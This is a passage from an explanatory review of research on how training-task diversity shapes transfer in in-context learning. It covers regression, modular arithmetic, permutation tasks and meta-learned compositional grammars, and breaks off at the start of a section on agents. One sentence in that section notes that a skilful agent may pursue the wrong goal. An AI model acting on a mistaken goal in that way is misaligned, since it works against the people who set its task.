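- With 8, 16 and 32 weights per task, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. It therefore grew about in proportion to the number of weights, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

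The slow growth in the last case is encouraging, since no training set could cover a large task space. But the new tasks came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so the experiment tests new settings within one family of tasks. Regression also tolerates small errors, because a network that infers nearly the right weights gets nearly the right answer.

### Modular arithmetic

Small errors in the inferred rule matter more in modular arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 7, only the remainder after division by 7 counts. Suppose each task has the rule z = ax + by mod 7, with a and b hidden, and one task's support examples show that (x, y) = (1, 1) gives 5 and (1, 2) gives 1. Then a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 1. Subtracting gives b = −4, which is 3 modulo 7, so a = 2. For the query (4, 5), the answer is 2·4 + 3·5 = 23, which leaves 2. If the network inferred the correct b but a = 3, it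 would be wrong for every query in which x is not zero.

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on this family with p = 29 in place of 7, which gives 29² = 841 possible tasks. The network reads a sequence of up to 32 examples and predicts each z from the examples before it, without being given a or b. The team held out some tasks and some number pairs (x, y), so the hardest test combined an unseen task with unseen pairs.

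Six-layer networks passed this test once training included at least 256 tasks, about 30% of the total. With fewer tasks, a network could still handle unseen numbers on the tasks it had trained on. It apparently matched the examples to a task it had memorised, which fails when no memorised task fits. Accuracy on the training tasks dropped as accuracy on new tasks rose, much as the regression transformers' training loss got somewhat worse. With p = 37 or 47, the networks needed more training tasks.

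The figure of 256 comes from favourable conditions. He and colleagues report the best of three runs, stopped early. They chose training tasks in groups of four that form rectangles in the grid of (a, b) pairs, so that a network that had learned one coefficient could reuse it. Every batch contained each task equally often, with the same inputs for all tasks. When they drew batches at random, the networks learned nothing. Because of the rectangles, most held-out tasks were probably new pairings of an a and a b that had each appeared in training in other pairs. This would be combinatorial interpolation in Kirk and colleagues' terms.

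### What the trained network computes

He and colleagues found that the networks solve new tasks in two ways. One is ratio matching. If the query is a multiple of an earlier example, the network can multiply that example's answer by the same factor. In the modulo-7 task above, the query (3, 6) is three times (1, 2), so its answer is three times 1, or 3. Applying the rule directly gives the same answer, since 2·3 + 3·6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

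Ratio matching can't handle (4, 5), which is not a multiple of either example. The network instead needs what He and colleagues call modular regression, which combines several examples to form the query. Three times (1, 1) plus (1, 2) makes (4, 5), so the same combination of their outputs gives 3·5 + 1·1 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 2. This method gives the correct answer without calculating a or b.

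The smallest network that transferred had two layers, and it relied on ratio matching even with many examples, which limited its accuracy. Modulo 29, there are 30 possible ratios between x and y, so if the examples have random ratios, ten of them cover about 29% of queries and 31 cover about 65%. A four-layer network also started with ratio matching, but by around ten examples it had switched to modular regression and was nearly always right. Two examples with different ratios determine the task, so even this network used more examples than an exact solver would need.

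The behavioural evidence comes from testing the networks on all 841 possible queries and comparing the correct answers with those that ratio matching alone could produce. In the first layer of the two-layer network, He and colleagues also found an attention head (a component that brings together information from different positions in the input) that arranges numbers around circles in the order of their logarithms. In modular arithmetic, as in ordinary arithmetic, logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For example, the base-27 logarithms of 2 and 3 modulo 29 are 15 and 19. Their sum, 34, is equivalent to 6 on a circle of 28 steps, and 6 is also the logarithm of 2·3. Multiplying by a constant therefore corresponds to a rotation around such a circle.

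In the four-layer network, queries with the same ratio y/x had similar internal states by the third layer. After two examples, the last layer separated only those queries whose ratio matched one of the examples, but after many, it grouped queries by the value of ax + by, as expected from modular regression. The circles lost their shape in networks that had trained on fewer tasks and did not transfer. The four-layer network also performed well when about 40% of the answers in a long sequence were wrong, which suggests that it combines many examples instead of relying on one.

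Together, these results are good evidence that the network calculates the answer to a new task rather than looking up a stored one. The explanation is still incomplete, because He and colleagues found no clear trace of how the network performs the additions and left careful testing of which attention heads it needs to later work.

### Transfer that fades with training

A network can also learn to transfer and then lose the ability. When He and colleagues trained six-layer networks on 256 tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell as training continued on the same data. The same sometimes happened with four-layer networks, but not with two-layer ones. The effect disappeared with more training tasks or more number pairs per task. He and colleagues think that a memorising circuit and a general one compete inside the network, and that a deep network has enough capacity for the memorising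 circuit to dominate eventually.

The regression experiments show the same pattern. In small transformers below the threshold, predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away towards the memorising estimator. Raventós and colleagues found that, for up to about 1,000 tasks, the training time before this turning point grew in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. Four times as many tasks therefore roughly doubled the time before transfer began to fade. Above the threshold they saw no turning point, even when they trained four times as long.

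Transfer fades below the threshold, which makes sense because the memorising solution takes longer to learn but reaches a lower training loss, so further training leads to it. Four-layer networks learned modular regression and two-layer networks did not, but the deeper networks could also lose that ability later by memorising the training tasks. Anyone who tests only the final network may wrongly conclude that it never transferred. Choosing when to stop requires monitoring held-out tasks during training, and a fair final score requires a separate set of tasks that was not used to make that choice.

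### Number, coverage and similarity

The number of training tasks is only one aspect of their diversity. A million regression tasks cover little of the task space if their weight vectors all point in nearly the same direction. The similarity of the training tasks to a particular test is a separate property, and a narrow training set may be ideal for a test that falls inside it.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much of the task space the training tasks covered. They kept the regression problem but used weight vectors of length 1, so that every task is a point on a sphere. They drew training tasks only from a cap around one pole, where a half-angle of 90 degrees gives a hemisphere and 180 degrees gives the whole sphere. They trained with an unlimited supply of tasks from each cap and tested on tasks in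 bands at every distance from the pole, with 49 solved examples in the input.

When the cap's half-angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well on tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noisy answers, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees. An ideal Bayesian learner with the training prior could not transfer outside the cap, because it can at best choose the nearest task inside, so the networks again transferred by departing from the Bayesian solution. When the input held few examples, however, networks trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks from the cap, because they had learned which tasks were likely.

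At the 120-degree threshold, the training tasks come from a cap that covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in the ten dimensions of the main experiment. Tasks outside the cap can still be quite different from any in training, since the farthest is 60 degrees from the nearest training task. The angular threshold stayed near 120 degrees when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions or the depth of the network, whereas the threshold in the number of tasks depends on both. The angular threshold did vary with the type of problem. It was about 135 degrees for a classification task, and either 60 or 135 degrees for small nonlinear functions, depending on how they sampled the parameters.

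Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each, drawn from caps of different sizes, to see how the number of tasks and their coverage interact. Networks trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks from their own cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded inside it but failed far outside, so adding more tasks of the same kind can improve transfer within that cap without extending it further. Networks succeeded everywhere only when trained on many tasks from a wide cap.

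#### Which unseen regions a network can reach

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically which gaps in its training tasks a network can fill. Suppose that half of the training tasks use only the first input number, such as y = 3x₁, and the rest use only the second, such as y = 5x₂. The task y = 2x₁ + 4x₂ never occurs in training, but it is a sum of tasks that do, so it lies in what mathematicians call their span. The task y = x₃ lies outside the span because no training task uses x₃.

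Kwon and colleagues study the simplest relative of a transformer, a single layer of linear attention, which they can solve exactly. They prove that with a long enough prompt, the optimal version of this network solves every task in the span as well as the noise allows, including combinations with zero prior weight. If the test tasks instead come from a space tilted by an angle θ away from the span, the expected squared error is

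$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$$

where q is the number of dimensions in the span. With q = 10 and no noise, the error is 2.5 at 30 degrees and 10 at 90 degrees, which is as bad as always answering zero. More support examples do not reduce it. In experiments, a six-layer transformer behaved the same way, and so did networks trained on nonlinear functions built from cosines or polynomials.

The linear network fills the gaps because it is too simple to record which combinations occurred. Its best weights depend on how much the training tasks vary in each direction, so the two halves of the training set together give the same weights as a set that mixes both inputs. The full Bayesian mixture would distinguish between the halves. In this model, diversity also shortens the long initial plateau in the training loss when groups of tasks share some directions, because the network learns the shared part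 first and the rest soon afterwards.

The span of the training tasks can't fully explain transfer, however. Even a narrow cap on a sphere contains vectors that span the whole space, yet the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow caps still failed on the far side. How much the training tasks vary in each direction apparently matters too. In a narrow cap, nearly all the weight vectors are close to the pole, so the other directions contribute little.

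Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, make this precise. They describe the training and test tasks by two covariance matrices, C_train and C_test, which record how much the weight vectors vary in each direction. For a simplified linear attention network, they derive an exact formula for the test error in the limit of high dimension. The part that depends on the match between training and test tasks is

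$$e_{\text{misalign}}=\tfrac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal{K})$$

where d is the number of dimensions. The matrix 𝒦 is large in directions where the training tasks vary little and small where they vary a lot. A crude substitute for 𝒦 is the inverse of C_train. If the training tasks have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another, this substitute makes a test task in the weaker direction four times as costly. The full version of 𝒦 also accounts for noise, a limited prompt and a limited number of training tasks.

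More training tasks therefore do not always help. When the test tasks match the training tasks well, the error falls as the number of training tasks grows. When the match is poor, the error can fall and then rise, or rise throughout. The test distribution also isn't always the best one to train on. Letey and colleagues found that with few training tasks, it can be better to exaggerate the strongest directions, because the network then learns those well instead of learning many poorly. The advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

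The formula comes from a very simple network, but it also accurately ranks test sets by the error of a two-layer transformer with standard attention. The rank correlation between predicted misalignment and actual error was 0.99. It was 0.96 for the crude version with the inverse of C_train, and only 0.39 for the inverted form of centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity measure.

In linear regression and modular arithmetic, tasks can be added together to make new tasks. Modulo 29, any two tasks (a, b) that are not multiples of each other can be scaled and added to produce all 841, so every held-out task is a linear combination of the training tasks. Many symbolic tasks lack this helpful property. Sorting rules and puzzles, for example, have no obvious equivalent of adding two tasks together. A threshold of a few hundred or a few thousand tasks in these experiments is therefore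 a poor guide to how many puzzles a network needs.

#### Similarity outside regression

Evidence from a more practical setting also favours similarity over diversity for its own sake. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, trained networks to detect faint earthquake signals in noisy recordings. Their 243 simulated tasks differ in source type and ground structure. They compared sampling all training tasks with equal probability to sampling unusual tasks more often, so that clusters of similar tasks no longer dominated.

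The diverse sampling lowered accuracy on held-out simulated tasks, where it had shifted training away from tasks resembling the test, and raised accuracy on recordings of real earthquakes, where it had shifted training towards such tasks. The study is only indirect evidence about zero-shot transfer, because Myren and colleagues fine-tuned the weights on every test task. They also did not vary the number of training tasks, and they compared only two ways of sampling on two test sets.

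The study by Myren and colleagues also shows how hard it is to measure task similarity in advance. They used CKA to compare the internal states of networks trained on different tasks. By this measure, the real recordings were moderately similar to the simulated ones, but the networks adapted to the real recordings more slowly than expected from the score. To find out how similar two symbolic tasks are, a researcher may have to test whether training on one helps with the other.

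### A negative result on permutations

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a more varied set of symbolic tasks and found no useful zero-shot transfer. Each task was to find one property of a permutation, which is an ordering of the numbers from 1 to n. For example, [3, 1, 4, 2] has two descents (places where the next number is smaller), no fixed points (numbers in their own position), and a longest increasing subsequence of length two. They divided 32 such properties into two pools of 16, trained transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 properties from one pool, and tested them on all 16 in the other, using three different divisions.

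With frozen weights, average accuracy on the unseen properties was 12.25% after training on one property and 16.72% after training on 16, but it did not rise steadily in between. Always giving the most common answer for each property would have scored 32.83%. In a separate experiment with 20 permutation tasks, accuracy on three held-out tasks was zero.

Meng and colleagues also examined whether the networks had learned useful features. They used 4,096 permutations with known answers to fit linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a property from a network's internal state. A probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always giving the average. The middle column of the table is calculated from the length of training, 20,000 steps of 64 examples each, assuming every property had an equal share of the examples.

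| Properties in training | Training examples per property | Average R² on unseen properties |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0 | 0.215 |
| 1 | 1,280,000 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 640,000 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 320,000 | 0.272 |
| 8 | 160,000 | 0.308 |
| 16 | 80,000 | 0.301 |

Training on more properties, at least up to eight, made unseen properties easier to decode from the networks. The gain is modest, since an untrained network already scores 0.215 and a network trained on a single property scores slightly lower. The networks still encoded some information about the unseen properties that they could not use in their answers.

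The most likely explanation is that the networks could not tell which property the test asked for. Their input contained a permutation and a symbol naming the property, with no support examples, and the symbol for an unseen property was as uninformative as the label "task 17". The regression and modular arithmetic networks, by contrast, received solved examples. Meng and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it follows from their design. If it is right, no amount of task diversity would have produced reliable answers. The comparison with the 32.83% baseline would also count less against the networks, because the baseline uses the most common answer to each unseen property, which the networks did not have either.

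The fine-tuning results give this reading some support. Meng and colleagues trained the networks further on 20 solved examples per new property. At a low learning rate, networks that had already learned 16 properties beat untrained networks by 11.71 percentage points. At a higher rate, the advantage fell to 2.96 points, so the benefit of the earlier training depends heavily on the learning rate.

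Two other differences may have contributed. Sixteen properties is far fewer than the 256 tasks that modular arithmetic required, and the properties do not share a single formula. The total amount of training was also fixed, so a network with 16 properties trained on each one only a sixteenth as often as a network with one. In a related experiment on integers, both the relatedness of the tasks and the amount of training affected accuracy. A network that learned eight integer tasks and was then fine-tuned on 20 examples of a new one, n − 1, answered 72.24% of questions correctly. Removing the task n + 1 from the original eight cut this to 16.62%. Expanding the eight tasks to 16 cut it to 21.02%, and doubling the amount of training then raised it only to 36.12%.

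A direct test would keep the permutations and the frozen weights but replace the unfamiliar symbol with a few solved examples, in both training and testing. It would also use far more than 16 properties while keeping the amount of training per property the same. If accuracy on new properties then rose, the missing examples and the small number of tasks would explain the failure. If accuracy stayed low, the success in modular arithmetic would look more like a result of its unusually regular structure.

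## Experiments on learning and combining new rules

Invented languages are a less regular test than modular arithmetic. Each language has several different rules, which the network must infer from a few translated phrases and then combine in new ways to answer the queries. The Bayesian theory does not establish whether a trained network can do this. Networks trained on many invented languages can translate most phrases of a new one correctly. Closer tests suggest that they do this mainly by fitting new words into familiar patterns, and that they can fail to combine rules they apply correctly one at a time. In all the main experiments here, the weights stay frozen on the new task and the input contains support examples.

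### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain a basic feature of human thought, which they called systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain why symbolic systems have this property by default. A system that represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), a relation with three slots, can also represent the second as I(b, c, a). A network could instead store each sentence as an unanalysed whole, so that understanding one would not guarantee understanding the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but objected that nothing in the theory of networks explained why minds always do. High accuracy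 alone therefore can't fully answer their challenge, but unsystematic behaviour undermines a claim to have met it.

### From new verbs to new grammars

Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, tried to teach networks systematicity through practice. Lake used SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "walk twice and look right" that a network must convert into a sequence of actions. In one SCAN test, the training data show "jump" only on its own, and the network must then carry out commands such as "jump twice". An ordinary network got 0.03% of these right. Lake trained a network with an external memory on many versions of SCAN, each with a different assignment of four verbs to four actions, but never the true assignment. At test time, the network received four support examples showing the verbs' true meanings and got 99.95% of the commands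 right.

The new task was very close to the training tasks, which used the other 23 of the 24 possible assignments. Lake therefore ran a harder version with 20 additional verbs and actions, in which training never paired "jump" with its true meaning. Accuracy was still 98.71%. The method helped much less with commands that required more actions than any in training. The network scored 16.64% on these, compared with 7.71% for an ordinary network.

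Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, applied the approach to whole grammars and named it meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). They trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 generated grammars. Each grammar has four words that stand for colours and three function words that repeat or rearrange colours. In this line of work, an episode is one grammar with its support examples and queries, and corresponds to one task.

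Lake and Baroni compared the network with people using an episode that has 14 support examples. These examples show each colour word on its own, each function word in simple phrases, and some combinations of function words. The examples below illustrate the episode's rules with one possible assignment of words to colours.

| Input | Output | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| dax | red | A colour word |
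| zup | yellow | A colour word that the support examples show only on its own |
| dax fep | red red red | "fep" repeats the colour before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green | "kiki" applies after the other function words |

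In the query "zup fep kiki lug", "zup" means yellow, so "zup fep" gives yellow yellow yellow. The word "lug" means blue, and "kiki" moves it to the front, so the answer is blue yellow yellow yellow. No support example combines "zup" with a function word, so the network can't copy an answer and has to infer what "fep" and "kiki" do from examples that contain other colours.

### The comparison with people

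Lake and Baroni gave this episode to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the queries exactly right. The most systematic of ten trained networks scored 100% when it always gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% when it sampled answers from its predicted probabilities. On queries whose answers were longer than any in the support examples, people scored 72.5% and the network scored 77.8% with sampling. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 support examples got every query wrong in all ten runs.

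People and the network also made similar kinds of errors. Both sometimes translated word by word, as if a function word stood for a colour. This accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. The resemblance comes partly from the training, in which Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with an imitation of a human error in about a fifth of queries. A symbolic model that was given the grammar and the same error tendencies predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

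The result is still impressive for such a small network. Lake and Baroni excluded from training every grammar that differed from the test grammar only in its words and colours, so the network could not have memorised it. However, Goodale and Mascarenhas note that people did the task without any equivalent of the network's meta-training, so the comparison is uneven in that respect.

Lake and Baroni concluded that MLC succeeds when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries look unlike its support examples. The main limit they acknowledged is that meta-learning alone would not let a standard network generalize to episodes outside the training distribution. Their other results fit this conclusion. On SCAN and on COGS, a benchmark that translates English sentences into logical formulas, MLC made errors on fewer than 1% of the test items that required using words in new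 combinations. It failed on all the items that required longer SCAN outputs or involved three types of new sentence structure in COGS.

### What the benchmark score measures

In November 2026, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, published a detailed test of MLC. They retrained the transformer, trained an LSTM on the same grammars, and also tested three transformers that Lake and Baroni had released. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

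1. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on new episodes from the training generator.
2. Behavioural evidence comes from changing the structure of the episodes in a controlled way and checking whether the network still applies the rules in its support examples.
3. Grammar-level evidence requires recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and showing that it accounts for the network's answers.

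Behavioural tests can show that a network is not applying rules systematically, but they can't prove that it is. Willkomm and colleagues leave the grammar level to future work. Research on network internals has so far explained only individual operations, such as applying a single function.

The transformer answered 95.2% of the benchmark's queries correctly and the LSTM 87.8%. But the 200 grammars in the benchmark contain little that is new. Willkomm and colleagues compared the forms of their rules, ignoring which word triggers each rule. In 178 grammars, all three forms had already occurred together in a training grammar. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained an unfamiliar form. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had earlier counted 179 grammars with familiar combinations. They pointed out that a network could do well by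 memorising patterns of operations and using the support examples only to find out which word goes with which operation.

Easy queries also dominate the average score. The transformer got over 99% right when the query contained no function word, but 74.0% when the outermost function could take whole phrases on both sides, as "kiki" does. Some episodes were much harder than the average suggests. In one that Woydt and colleagues examined, "gazzer" triples a colour and "fep" doubles whatever comes before it. The only support example with "fep" is a colour word followed by "gazzer fep", and its output is six circles. Since "gazzer" accounts for three, "fep" must double them. The released network they tested often treated "fep" as tripling too, and only 41% of its sampled answers in this episode were right. All five networks in the later study scored between 37% and 42% on the same episode, so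 the problem isn't peculiar to one training run.

More support examples did not help the transformer either. Its accuracy on queries from freshly generated grammars fell from about 90% with 14 examples, the number used in training, to 2% with 40. The LSTM, which stores the examples in a separate memory, stayed between 80% and 83%. The transformer reads all the examples as one long input, so the drop probably reflects the unfamiliar input length more than the model's ability to infer rules. Still, the drop shows that the transformer's high accuracy with 14 examples depends on the format of the training episodes.

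### Longer inputs

Training queries and answers had at most eight tokens (words or colours). Willkomm and colleagues varied the query length while keeping answers within eight tokens. The transformer's accuracy fell steadily as queries grew to eight tokens, then collapsed just beyond that length.

| Query length | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 98.4% |
| 8 tokens | 64.5% |
| 9 tokens | 16.3% |
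| 10 tokens or more | below 1% |

Willkomm and colleagues compared queries of different lengths while keeping the grammar and the support examples the same, in case longer queries had come from harder grammars. Accuracy still dropped, from 92.7% at three tokens to 67.1% at eight. The transformer could reproduce nearly all the support examples, so it had access to the evidence.

The transformer also made errors on queries without function words. A string such as "dax wif lug dax" only requires looking up each word and writing the colours in order. The transformer got 64.0% of these strings right when they had eight words and a mixture of colours, and almost none when they had nine. It got 98.8% right when the string was the same word eight times. Part of the difficulty with long queries is therefore keeping track of many different items in order, which is separate from any difficulty with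 rules.

Accuracy also depends on how a query divides into parts. Willkomm and colleagues added a function that swaps what is on either side of it, and tested it on seven-token queries. Accuracy was 74–78% when one side had a single word and 36–51% when both sides had several, although the rule and the query length were the same. If a system had learned "swap the two sides" as a general operation, its accuracy should not depend so strongly on the position of the function word.

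Both networks failed on long answers, evidently because they had learned that answers end after eight tokens. Even when Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight correct colours of a longer answer, both networks assigned a probability of at least 98% to stopping there.

### Rules with a new form

Willkomm and colleagues then changed the rules themselves. As a control, they used function words that combine two colours into a seven-colour pattern. They chose 19 patterns that had occurred in training only with function words defined to take longer phrases. The transformer applied these new pairings with 95% accuracy, compared with 96% for familiar pairings.

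The transformer did far worse when a rule broke a convention that all the training grammars shared. In training, for example, a function word always came after its first argument, as in "dax fep". When the function word came first, as in "fep dax", accuracy was 45%. With a function that took three arguments, accuracy was 34%, although the transformer reproduced every support example of that rule. With a function that ignored its second argument and repeated its first, accuracy was 31%. The changed rules were demonstrated as often as the familiar ones.

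One of the conventions was that every colour word stands for exactly one colour. Willkomm and colleagues tested episodes that broke it, for example by making "dax" mean blue yellow. The support examples never showed "dax" alone, but its meaning could be worked out from phrases that contained it. When asked for "dax" alone, both networks gave a single colour every time, even in episodes where they had reproduced all 14 support examples.

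Willkomm and colleagues take the contrast between new pairings and changed conventions as evidence that the networks substitute new words into known patterns instead of inferring rules. This reading is plausible, but the contrast is weaker than it first appears. In training, a seven-colour rule almost always applied to single words, because longer phrases would have exceeded the eight-token limit. As Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge, examples of a new pairing therefore look the same as examples of a familiar rule, and only the hidden grammar is new. The transformer also had trouble reproducing the support examples for some of the changed rules. It reproduced only 68–69% of them when a two-argument function word stood before or after both arguments, so these cases are poor tests of whether it can transfer a rule it has learned. The three-argument rule does not have this problem, but the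 two-colour word partly does, because the transformer reproduced only 79% of the support examples that contained it. However, it reproduced all 14 support examples in 328 of the 1,000 episodes, and still gave a single colour in all 328.

### Chains of familiar rules

The most troubling failure for MLC involves only familiar rules and familiar lengths. Willkomm and colleagues built episodes with two function words, here called f and g. The word f swaps what stands on either side of it, and g keeps both sides in order. Consider this query, with the same colours as before:

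"dax f wif g lug f zup"

Like 2 + 3 × 4, it is ambiguous until the order of operations is known. The support examples settle the order, and Willkomm and colleagues confirmed this by checking every grammar from the generator that fits them. In this case, the steps are:

1. "wif g lug" gives green blue.
2. The first f swaps red with green blue, which gives green blue red.
3. The last f moves yellow to the front, which gives yellow green blue red.

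Willkomm and colleagues also gave the transformer the two halves of the problem separately. The inner query, "dax f wif g lug", covers steps 1 and 2. The outer query, "wif lug dax f zup", supplies the correct inner result as plain colour words and covers only step 3. Across 5,000 such sets, the transformer answered 100% of the inner queries and 98.8% of the outer queries correctly, but none of the full queries. In a second version, which used g, f and g in that order and reversed the order of operations, the transformer answered every part correctly but only 2.6% of the full queries.

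In the first version, the transformer wrongly reversed all four colours in 80.5% of responses. Reversing them all would be correct if all three function words were f, and the transformer answered such queries perfectly. Query length and the number of function words therefore can't explain the failure by themselves. However, full reversal is an easy shortcut, so success on those queries doesn't show that the transformer can carry out three separate operations.

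The human-like errors in MLC's training data do not explain the failures either. A released network that Lake and Baroni trained without those errors scored 0% and 2.0% on the same two kinds of chain. The LSTM's results are uninformative here because it usually failed on the separate parts as well.

### Which failures Lake and Baroni had foreseen

Some of these failures follow from Lake and Baroni's condition that a new episode must resemble the training episodes. The figures below are for the retrained transformer.

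| Test | Accuracy | Foreseen by Lake and Baroni? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries one token longer than any in training | 16.3% | Yes |
| A function word before its argument | 45% | Yes |
| Queries that grow from two to eight tokens | Falls from 98.4% to 64.5% | No |
| A swap with several words on both sides, seven tokens | 36–51% | No |
| A chain whose two parts the network answers correctly | 0% or 2.6% | No |

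Willkomm and colleagues also say that the contrast between new pairings and changed conventions was not predicted. This is only partly fair, because Lake and Baroni's condition predicts failure on rule forms that never occurred in training.

Rarity in training can't be the whole explanation for MLC's errors on long queries. These queries are within the trained range, but only 8% of training queries have six or more tokens, and Li and Teng's bounds show that a good average score guarantees little about rare cases. However, functions that produce eight colours from one or two words are even rarer, at about 0.2% of training items, and the transformers still applied them with at least 94% accuracy. Those queries only require putting new colours into a pattern that the support examples display. The network seems to struggle when it has to use the result of one operation as the input to another,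 as chains require.

Goodale and Mascarenhas had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. In their tests, MLC did poorly on rules only slightly outside its training distribution and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it.

### The same method on spatial puzzles

MLC has also produced strong results outside language. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured objects on a ten-by-ten grid. In each episode, an object's shape, its colour and a particular neighbouring object each trigger a different transformation. For example, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects might flip, and objects next to a grey diagonal might grow upwards. A green L-shaped object next to the diagonal would then undergo all three changes.

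The network receives 12 support examples, six with one transformation and six with two, and must predict the result of applying all three transformations together. Mondorf and colleagues also excluded some sets of three transformations from training. For instance, a network might practise moving, rotating and reflecting an object, and then be tested on moving, rotating and extending one. Their transformer had 5.7 million parameters and outperformed the much larger general-purpose models o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It performed about as well as the winner of the 2024 ARC Prize, a puzzle contest with hidden test tasks, although that system has 8 billion parameters and trains further on the test task. This is good evidence that training on some combinations of transformations can transfer to new ones, at least when the new combinations closely resemble the old.

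The success depended heavily on which compositions the network had practised. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the two-step compositions from meta-training, accuracy on three-step compositions fell from 87% to 21%. Willkomm and colleagues interpret this as the same dependence on practised combinations that they found in the grammar task. But two-step examples also show how transformations interact, so some of the drop may have occurred because the network lacked that information. Even so, accuracy should have fallen less if the network had learned to apply each transformation in turn.

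Willkomm and colleagues cite earlier evidence of the same tendency from a 2021 paper by Mitchell, Finn and Manning, which found that meta-learned sequence models tend to fit the distribution of their training tasks instead of acquiring a general preference for compositional solutions.

### The case for the defence

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that neural networks should be compared with people, not with perfect rule use. People also make mistakes applying rules, as the 80.7% score shows, and they struggle with sentences with many nested clauses. Linguists usually attribute the trouble with nested clauses to limited memory rather than to not having the rule. Some failures of neural networks on long inputs may have a similar explanation.

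This defence explains the results on length better than those on chains. A limited capacity to track items would explain why accuracy declines as queries grow, including on strings without function words. It is less clear why such a limit would leave accuracy nearly perfect on both parts of a chain but reduce it to zero on the whole. But nobody knows how people would do on these chains or on the changed rules, because Lake and Baroni did not test their participants on either. Willkomm and colleagues therefore do not claim that people would do better. Their results show that MLC does not reliably apply the rules of a grammar, but not whether it makes errors where people do.

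People often learn better when examples of the same kind come in blocks than when different kinds are mixed. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a meta-trained network that showed the same advantage and composed rules correctly for new combinations of colours and animals. This supports meta-learning as a model of some human behaviour, but a network could show this advantage from blocking without being able to chain rules reliably.

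The test format may also disadvantage the network, because MLC must produce each answer in one attempt, without writing down intermediate results or checking its answer against the support examples. Woydt and colleagues regard this as a major weakness and argue that such systems need to test and correct the rules they infer. The chain results suggest that intermediate steps could help a great deal. If the transformer solved the inner query first and passed the result to the outer query, it should get nearly 99% of the first kind of chain right. Something would still have to split the query in the right place, which the researchers did in the experiment.

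Griffiths and colleagues also argue that networks acquire compositional skills when training gives them incentive and practice. A wider range of training grammars may well remove many of the failures described here. MLC's generator never placed a function word first, never gave a colour word two colours and never produced more than eight tokens. All three limits would be easy to change. The regression experiments also showed that a network's method can change once it has trained on enough different tasks.

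### An experiment that could decide the matter

Willkomm and colleagues suggest training MLC on a wider distribution and repeating their tests to see whether the failure on chains remains, disappears or moves elsewhere. The repeated tests would need to use chains that are still missing from the training data, because success on chains added to training could come from practice.

One version would train several networks, each on a different number of chain patterns, but with the same total amount of training and the same range of chain lengths. The researchers would then test every network on the same held-out chains, some within the trained range of lengths and others one step longer than any in training. They would again test the parts of each chain separately, to distinguish a failure to combine rules from a failure to learn them.

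If wider practice only extends the network's range, it will solve practised chains and close variants of them, but it will still fail on other chains even when it answers their parts correctly. If it has learned to use rules, its accuracy on held-out chains should approach the level predicted by its accuracy on the parts, whichever chains the researchers leave out. Success on chains with an extra step would be stronger evidence of rule use, though failure might reflect only the familiar difficulty with longer chains. Testing people on the same chains would show whether the network is less systematic than people or only less systematic than a perfect symbolic system.

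## Agents trained in generated worlds

The networks tested on invented grammars had to produce each answer in one attempt. An agent can apply one rule, see the result and apply another rule to it, which should make chains of rules easier. But it also has to find its own evidence, and its mistakes can ruin the task. Agents trained in large generated worlds have transferred to many new tasks built from familiar parts, but much more rarely to new kinds of task. A skilful agent may also pursue the wrong goal. Except where noted, the agents' weights stay frozen on the new task.

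### What acting adds to predicting

In the modular arithmetic experiments, the researchers supplied the support examples, and a wrong answer did not affect anything that came later. An agent might instead have to produce a purple cube in a room with a yellow sphere, a black cube and a black pyramid. One hidden rule turns the sphere and the black cube into a purple cube when they are close together. Another makes the sphere and the pyramid vanish.

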